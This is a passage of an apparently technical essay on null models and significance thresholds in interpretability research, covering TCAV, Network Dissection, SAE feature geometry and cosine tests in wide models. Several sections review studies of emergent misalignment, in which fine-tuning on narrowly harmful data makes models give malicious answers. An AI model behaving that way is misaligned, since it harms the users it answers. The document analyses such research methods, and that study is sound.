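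Randomising every weight except the trained embeddings tests what the later layers add. If the embeddings are randomised as well, the comparison tests what the whole model has learned. A random transformer with trained embeddings can be surprisingly capable. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) trains only the embeddings and leaves all other weights random, to test which functions the random layers can already compute. For a milder control, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests randomising a single block of layers, rotating the activations at one layer, or using a partly trained checkpoint.

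One random network is not enough, because the spread between random networks determines whether a difference is significant. Testing 12 layers with a Bonferroni correction would take at least 239 random networks, although the maxT procedure would need fewer. Training probes on that many networks is feasible, but training SAEs often isn't. Heap and colleagues needed about 70 GPU hours for each version of Pythia-6.9B, so the 19 random copies needed for a p-value of 0.05 would take about 1,330 GPU hours. They repeated their experiment with five seeds only for the smallest model.

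A finding can also be true when a random network scores just as well. In the part-of-speech test, most layers of BERT were no better than random ones, but their activations still contained part-of-speech information. Much of it was already in the token embeddings and survived the random layers. Similarly, Staats and colleagues' image classifier needed the exact output of two layers that training had never changed. A matching random network therefore doesn't refute the claim that a layer contains some information, but the evidence that training put it there is how far the trained network exceeds the random ones.

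## How interpretability papers set their thresholds

Of nine papers that cover the main practices, only two derive a cut-off from a null distribution. The others use a round number, show a fixed number of top scores or set no cut-off. The 0.5 cut-off for universal neurons and the 0.7 cut-off for matching SAE features were also chosen by judgement. Recomputing the chance levels doesn't overturn the main conclusions of the papers with fixed cut-offs, because the scores that matter are far above isotropic chance. The null model is usually the weaker point, because it can be much easier to beat than the claim requires.

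### Testing concept directions in image classifiers

Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) measures whether a human concept, such as stripes, affects a network's classifications. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) collect pictures of striped things and random pictures. They train a linear classifier to separate the two sets by their activations at one layer, and use the direction perpendicular to the decision boundary as the concept's direction. For each zebra picture, they check whether a small step in this direction would raise the network's score for "zebra". The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which it would.

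Any set of pictures yields a direction, though the direction may be meaningless. To guard against this, Kim and colleagues retrain the direction about 500 times, each time against a new batch of random pictures, and use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5. A Bonferroni correction for two tests halves the significance cut-off. In one layer of GoogLeNet, the concept "dotted" had a high score for zebras, but the test correctly rejected it.

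The average score for a random direction is correctly 0.5, but the 500 directions are not independent because they all use the same concept pictures. Suppose the "concept" is a fixed set of random pictures, each batch has as many pictures as this set, and the direction is the difference between the set's average and the batch's. With isotropic activations, any two of the 500 directions have a cosine of about 0.5. If a step in one direction also affects all zebra pictures alike, each run gives a score of 0 or 1, and the average over many runs is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. In the t-test at a 5% significance level with the correction, any average outside roughly 0.45 to 0.55 is significant, so about 90% of meaningless concepts would pass.

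A better null model would replace the concept pictures with many random sets, repeat the whole procedure for each set, and compare the real concept's average score with the random sets' average scores. The correction also accounts for only two tests, although Kim and colleagues show golf ball results for three textures at ten layers, which makes 30 tests.

The TCAV paper's strongest evidence comes from an experiment that doesn't depend on the t-test. The paper trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written on them, and varied how often the captions were wrong. Each network's accuracy on pictures without captions showed how much it relied on the image. For cabs, the networks relied mainly on the image however reliable the captions were, and the TCAV score for the image concept was high throughout. For cucumbers, both reliance on the image and the TCAV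 score grew as the captions became less reliable.

### A fixed cut-off for overlap

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, looked for individual units that detect recognisable concepts. For each unit, they marked the parts of pictures where its activation was in the top 0.5%. They compared these areas with the areas that people had labelled with each of 1,197 concepts, such as colours, materials and objects. The score is intersection over union (IoU), the area that both cover divided by the area that at least one covers. A unit counts as a detector of its best-matching concept if the IoU is above 0.04. They say that other cut-offs change the number of detectors but not how the networks rank.

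An IoU of 0.04 sounds low, but unrelated areas score much lower. If the unit's marks cover a fraction a of the pixels, the concept covers a fraction c, and the two are independent, then

IoU ≈ ac / (a + c − ac)

When a unit marks 0.5% of the pixels (a = 0.005), its chance score cannot exceed 0.005, one eighth of the 0.04 cut-off. If the concept also covers 0.5% of the pixels, the chance score is 0.0025. To pass the cut-off for such a concept, a unit needs almost 8% of its marked area to lie on the concept, about 15 times the 0.5% expected by chance.

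Even in a search of 1,197 concepts, unrelated areas are very unlikely to pass the cut-off by chance. If a unit's marks consisted of only 100 independent patches of equal size, each wholly on or wholly off the concept, the probability that any concept would pass would still be below one in 1,000. The real marks come from many thousands of pictures, so the true probability should be far lower.

Bau and colleagues also used a stricter null model, a random rotation of the 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer. As in the test of universal neurons, the rotation removes only the layer's division into units. After it, 80% fewer distinct concepts had a detector, and partial rotations caused smaller drops. This supports the conclusion in the longer version, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), that the units are more interpretable than an arbitrary basis.

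But some random mixtures of units also pass the cut-off. If a layer has detectors for 100 distinct concepts, a rotated version would still have detectors for about 20. An IoU above 0.04 is therefore good evidence that a unit responds to something related to the concept, but weaker evidence that the network has a unit dedicated to it. The labels can also be wrong. For units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer that people could interpret, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of labels written by people.

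### What 954 standard deviations can mean

*The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud et al., 2024) studies how SAE feature directions are arranged in Gemma-2 2B at three scales and uses a different kind of baseline at each.

At the middle scale, "The Geometry of Concepts" tested whether features that are active in the same texts also point in similar directions. It divided about 16,000 features into groups, called lobes, based on which features were active together within blocks of 256 tokens across 50,000 documents. One lobe, for example, was active mainly on code and mathematics. The paper then clustered the same features by the cosine similarity of their directions and measured how well the two groupings agreed. In a second test, a classifier tried to predict each feature's lobe from its direction.

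The team used a suitable randomised baseline for each test, shuffling the cluster labels for the first and replacing the feature directions with random ones for the second. The real results were 954 and 74 standard deviations above these baselines. The team tried five measures of co-activity and reported the significance for the best one, but results this far above the baselines would remain significant after any correction for five choices.

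With so many features, even modest agreement is extremely statistically significant, so 954 standard deviations doesn't imply strong agreement. The agreement score, adjusted mutual information, is about 0 for unrelated groupings and 1 for identical ones. If both methods divided 16,384 features into two equal groups, shuffling the labels would give a standard deviation of about 0.00006, so 954 standard deviations would be a score of only 0.06. Two groupings would get that score if they agreed on 64% of features, compared with 50% by chance. With ten equal groups, 954 standard deviations would be a score of about 0.16.

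Shuffling the labels also tests only whether features' directions are related at all to their co-activity. For example, how often a feature is active might affect both. Shuffling labels only among features that are active about equally often would test whether the lobes reflect more than differences in how often features are active.

At the smallest scale, the team looked for "crystals", which are parallelograms such as the one that man, woman, king and queen should form. They found mostly noise among the SAE features. They then examined the model's activations for related words, such as countries and their capitals, and found that irrelevant properties such as word length distorted the parallelograms. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which finds the directions that best separate labelled groups, made the word pairs cluster much more clearly by relation.

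However, LDA can produce clear clusters even from random labels. Gemma-2 2B has 2,304 dimensions, so with up to about 2,300 word pairs, unregularised LDA can generally find a projection that collapses each group to a single point. The paper describes no shuffled control for this step. One could shuffle the relations among the word pairs before running LDA, or fit the projection on some pairs and test it on others.

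At the largest scale, Li and colleagues used an isotropic cloud of points as the null model. The variances along the principal components of the features fell roughly as a power law, with an exponent of −0.47 in the middle layer. By that law, the largest variance is 8.7 times the hundredth largest. In an isotropic cloud of 16,384 points in 2,304 dimensions, the ratio would be only about 1.1. The data rule out an isotropic cloud, but few people would expect trained features to form one. They also made a more informative comparison, between the features and the model's activations, whose variances fell more slowly.

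### Cosines between behaviour directions

Fine-tuning a language model on narrowly harmful data, such as bad medical advice, can make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Soligo and others argued in 2025 that this happens because different harmful datasets all push the model along the same "misalignment direction". They reported cosine similarities mostly above 0.8 between the directions from different datasets.

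Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tested the claim on datasets in different formats. They fine-tuned two models with 5,120-dimensional residual streams, extracted a misalignment direction from each fine-tuned version and averaged the cosines between these directions over all layers. One dataset expressed unpopular aesthetic preferences, such as a fondness for badly tuned recorders. The last column compares each average with the isotropic standard deviation for a single pair, 0.014.

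| Training sets | Model | Average cosine | Shared squared length | Standard deviations from 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical advice and aesthetic preferences, both as chat | Qwen2.5-32B | 0.80 | 64% | 57 |
| Medical advice and financial advice | Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.77 | 59% | 55 |
| Medical advice as chat and as code | Qwen2.5-32B | 0.46 | 21% | 33 |
| Financial advice and insecure code | Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.18 | 3% | 13 |
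| Medical advice and insecure code | Olmo-3.1-32B | −0.04 | 0.2% | −3 |
| Medical advice as chat and aesthetic preferences as code | Qwen2.5-32B | −0.12 | 1% | −9 |

Changing the content while keeping the chat format left a cosine of 0.80, but rewriting the same medical advice as code lowered it to 0.46. The high cosines depend on shared format as well as shared harmfulness. An isotropic test would have missed this, because under it even the cosine of 0.18 between financial advice and insecure code would be overwhelming evidence of a relation. Li and colleagues instead compare the cosines with each other and conclude that there is no general misalignment direction.

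An intervention supports them. Removing the medical model's misalignment direction from its activations made it less misaligned, but removing the same direction from the insecure-code model made that model significantly more misaligned.

Noise in the estimated directions can also lower cosines. If r is the cosine between two estimates of the same direction from independent samples, noise in one estimate multiplies its cosine with any other direction by about √r. For example, a true cosine of 0.65 would appear as 0.46 if r were 0.5. Rewriting data in a different format also weakened the misalignment, which could make its direction harder to estimate. Noise alone is unlikely to explain the intervention's result, though, because removing a meaningless direction should have little effect.

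*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) compares five ways of finding a direction for behaviours such as deception. It interprets cosines well below 1 as a sign that the methods found different directions. This inference is safe only if the directions that a single method finds on different data have a cosine near 1 with each other.

### A cut-off of three standard deviations

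Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, state their chance level explicitly. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint toward a wrong answer, such as a professor's opinion, and designed steering vectors to make the models mention the hint in their written reasoning. For residual streams of 2,560 to 4,096 dimensions, they give the standard deviation of the cosine between random isotropic vectors as 0.016 to 0.020, and say that a cosine beyond ±0.05 exceeds three standard deviations.

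This is correct for the two larger models, but in the smallest, 0.05 is only 2.5 standard deviations. The paper reports 24 pairs of vectors for each model. If all 72 pairs were isotropic and unrelated, the probability that at least one would pass the cut-off is about 30%. This doesn't change the paper's conclusion, because the vectors it describes as aligned have cosines of 0.49 to 0.82.

Nguyen and colleagues state a chance level of 0.05, but in practice they judge alignment by effect size. In Gemma-3 12B, they reasonably describe one vector as unaligned, although its cosines with the other three are −0.13, −0.15 and −0.20, which are 8 to 12 standard deviations from zero.

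Anisotropy is a bigger problem than the number of comparisons. In Gemma-3 4B, where steering had almost no effect, two of the vectors had a cosine of −0.84, which the paper reports without interpreting. If the paired differences share a dominant axis, vectors for different hints could easily point in nearly the same or opposite directions. The sign-flipped controls for Qwen3-14B had a cosine spread of 0.58 for this reason. If the spread is similar here, cosines of 0.49 to 0.82 would be unremarkable. Flipping the signs of the differences for each hint and recomputing the cosines would measure the spread.

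*Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) shows how an average can hide this kind of spread. Its directions for 385 personality traits came from a model with 3,584 dimensions. Their average cosine over all 73,920 pairs was 0.003, but one principal component accounted for 36.6% of the variance. The cosines should therefore have a standard deviation of at least about 0.37, by the formula for effective dimension, compared with 0.017 for isotropic directions. If they are roughly normally distributed, about nine in ten pairs would have cosines beyond ±0.05. The paper includes the caveat that a low average doesn't imply isotropy.

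### A cut-off chosen in advance

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, set a cut-off before running the comparison. Nadaf ran Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which has 5,120 dimensions, on the same answers twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. The differences in activations defined a "persona" subspace for each of four subject areas.

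Nadaf's persona subspaces for different areas had an overlap of 0.51, where 1 means identical subspaces. The overlap is the projection kernel divided by the number of dimensions. Random four-dimensional subspaces would have an average overlap of 0.0008, so the personas' overlap is 657 times the chance level. But writing-style subspaces extracted in the same way had an overlap of 0.80, more than 1,000 times the chance level. An overlap hundreds of times the chance level is therefore not specific to personas.

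To test whether persona was merely a kind of style, Nadaf decided in advance to count the shared persona and style subspaces as distinct if their overlap was below 0.30. Persona's overlap was 0.18 with style and 0.10 with topic. Each subspace has eight dimensions, so chance would give an overlap of 0.0016, with a standard deviation of about 0.0003. Persona therefore counted as distinct from style even though their overlap was about 600 standard deviations above chance.

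That is reasonable, since the question was whether style explains most of the persona subspace, not whether the two are unrelated. Nadaf acknowledges that they are not orthogonal. Chance calculations can't determine whether 0.30 is the right cut-off, and a cut-off of 0.15 would have reversed the result. Setting the cut-off in advance at least rules out choosing it to fit the data.

Nadaf also shows how much the null model can matter. Fine-tuning three models on different harmful datasets shifted their activations in similar directions, with a similarity of 0.90 after he removed a component common to all three. The isotropic baseline was 0.014, but random adapters put through the same steps scored 0.11. The similarity is well above chance either way, but it is 64 times the isotropic baseline and 8 times the random-adapter baseline.

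### Nine papers compared

*Steering at the Source* (2026) compared persona vectors from different layers of the same model and found that they changed direction sharply at certain layers. To check whether all activations change there, it repeated the comparison with activations from 1,000 general questions. Those activations changed at other layers, or not sharply at all. This baseline needs no cut-off because it tests one specific alternative explanation.

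| Paper | Score | Dimensions | Comparisons | Compared with | Cut-off and reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kim and colleagues | share of a class's pictures that respond to a concept | more than 40,000 in GoogLeNet's convolutional layers | several concepts at up to ten layers | a score of 0.5 | t-test, to reject unstable concepts |
| Bau and colleagues | overlap of active and labelled areas | 256 units in the rotation test | 1,197 concepts per unit | rotated units | 0.04; other values give the same ranking of networks |
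| Li and colleagues (2024) | agreement between two groupings of features | 2,304 | about 16,000 features, five measures | shuffled labels, random directions | none; distance from chance |
| Yamagiwa and colleagues | projection kernel | 768, in subspaces of 64 | 9,504 pairs of heads per kind of weight | random subspaces | top 20 pairs, for display |
| Nadaf | overlap of subspaces | 5,120 | persona with style and with topic | random subspaces | 0.30; fixed in advance |
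| Nguyen and colleagues | cosine | 2,560 to 4,096 | 72 pairs | isotropic directions | 0.05; about three standard deviations |
| Li and colleagues (2026) | cosine | 5,120 | six pairs of datasets at every layer | pairs with the same or different formats | none; compared with earlier values above 0.8 |
| *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* | average cosine | 3,584 | 73,920 pairs | zero | none; used to rule out a dominant shared direction |
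| *Steering at the Source* | cosine between layers | 3,584 and 4,096 | all pairs of layers | activations on general text | none; compares where sharp changes occur |

Selecting a fixed number of top scores, as Yamagiwa and colleagues do in their diagrams, is useful for display but can't serve as a test, because scores from random weights also have a top 20. The team also included versions with the top 10 and top 30, so readers can see how much the diagrams depend on the number chosen.

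Selecting top scores can also distort later analysis. Across all pairs of heads, the projection kernel and the composition score had rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.89. Among pairs in the top 3% by either score, the correlations were −0.25 for queries, −0.11 for keys and 0.19 for values. Yamagiwa and colleagues conclude that the two scores behave differently for high-scoring pairs. But a pair needs only one high score to enter this group, which itself weakens the correlation. For normally distributed scores, this selection alone would lower it to roughly 0.1 to 0.3. Selection can therefore explain the result for values, but the results for queries and keys suggest a real difference.

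### Significance is a low bar in wide models

In 4,096 dimensions, a cosine of 0.08 is more than five standard deviations from zero, but the two directions share only 0.6% of their squared length. The gap between significance and effect size grows with the width of the model:

| Dimensions | Cosine at three standard deviations | Shared squared length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 768 | 0.108 | 1.2% |
| 4,096 | 0.047 | 0.2% |
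| 12,288 | 0.027 | 0.07% |

When the cosine similarity of two vectors is three standard deviations from its chance mean of zero, the vectors share 9/d of their squared length, where d is the model's width. A researcher who applies the same three-standard-deviation threshold to wider models will therefore accept weaker relations.

Suppose that examples with and without a behaviour differ only along a direction a, by five standard deviations, with equal noise in all directions. A detector that uses a will almost always score an example with the behaviour above one without it. If the researcher instead uses a direction b that has a cosine of 0.08 with a, the separation falls to 0.4 standard deviations, and the detector ranks the pair correctly only about 61% of the time. For steering, moving an activation one unit along a would require adding 12.5 units of b, nearly all of it in directions unrelated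 to a.

A small cosine can still matter if one of the vectors is very long. If directions a and b have a cosine of 0.08, a component that writes a vector of length 100 along b moves the activation 8 units along a, which may be more than any other component does. A paper that reports a low but significant cosine should therefore also give the vectors' lengths or measure the effect directly.

### When a paper can leave out the test

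Some cosines are so high that testing them against isotropic random directions adds nothing. In 5,120 dimensions, the probability that an isotropic pair reaches a cosine of 0.8 is below 10⁻¹¹⁰⁰, so no feasible search would find such a pair by chance. This argument works only for the isotropic null model. In Qwen, the directions for "ethics" and "moral" had a cosine of 0.90, which was still within the chance range for vectors with the model's own covariance. A paper that finds a high cosine therefore still needs to report the cosines between unrelated directions from the same model and method.

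The other argument is that an experiment on the model's behaviour makes the geometric test unnecessary. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) uses a relative of the SAE to find what fine-tuning changed in a model. The feature most responsible for emergent misalignment had the highest cosine of all features with two persona directions, at only 0.171 and 0.175. The feature's index shows that the dictionary has more than 14,000 entries. The highest cosine among 14,000 random directions would average about 0.14 in 768 dimensions and 0.06 in 4,096, so the match is probably above isotropic chance, although the feature accounts for only about 3% of each persona direction's squared length. *Delta-Crosscoder* uses the cosines as a secondary check, and its main evidence is that steering with the feature changed several kinds of misaligned behaviour, so a p-value for the cosines would add little.

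Behavioural evidence can also show which geometric differences matter. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* extracted directions for the same traits while a model played different personas. The directions differed between personas, and these differences corresponded to how well steering and probes worked. *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior* reports high cosines between the weight changes from different harmful datasets. It also found that models interpolated between the fine-tuned ones stayed harmful, which the cosines alone could not have shown.

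Cosine similarity doesn't always predict behaviour, however. Nguyen and colleagues found that a steering vector trained on one set of questions also worked on a second set, although its cosine with the vector trained on the second set was only 0.04. In a different model, vectors with cosines of 0.30 to 0.64 had no consistent effect on behaviour. A cosine is therefore a poor substitute for testing behaviour directly.

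The experiment also needs a null model. When Nadaf removed the persona subspace from the model's activations throughout fine-tuning, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%. Removing a random subspace of the same dimension left them at 27.5%. But a random subspace of eight dimensions or fewer accounts for less than 0.2% of the activation variance on average, so removing it barely disturbs the model. The persona subspace may account for much more, and removing it also stopped the model from learning the narrow training task. Nadaf notes that he didn't run a control matched for how much the model uses the subspace. Such a control would show whether the effect is specific to personas or would follow from removing any heavily used subspace.

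Even a well-controlled intervention may not identify the mechanism that a model normally uses. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that several pathways in a network can each be enough to produce the same behaviour. Changing one can change the behaviour even if the model usually relies on another.

A paper can reasonably leave out the geometric test when it uses the score only to choose what to intervene on, and the intervention has a control of similar size. The test is needed when the geometry is itself the finding, as in claims that different datasets produce the same direction or that two concepts have separate directions. Leaving it out is also risky when the score is modest and is the highest found in a large search.
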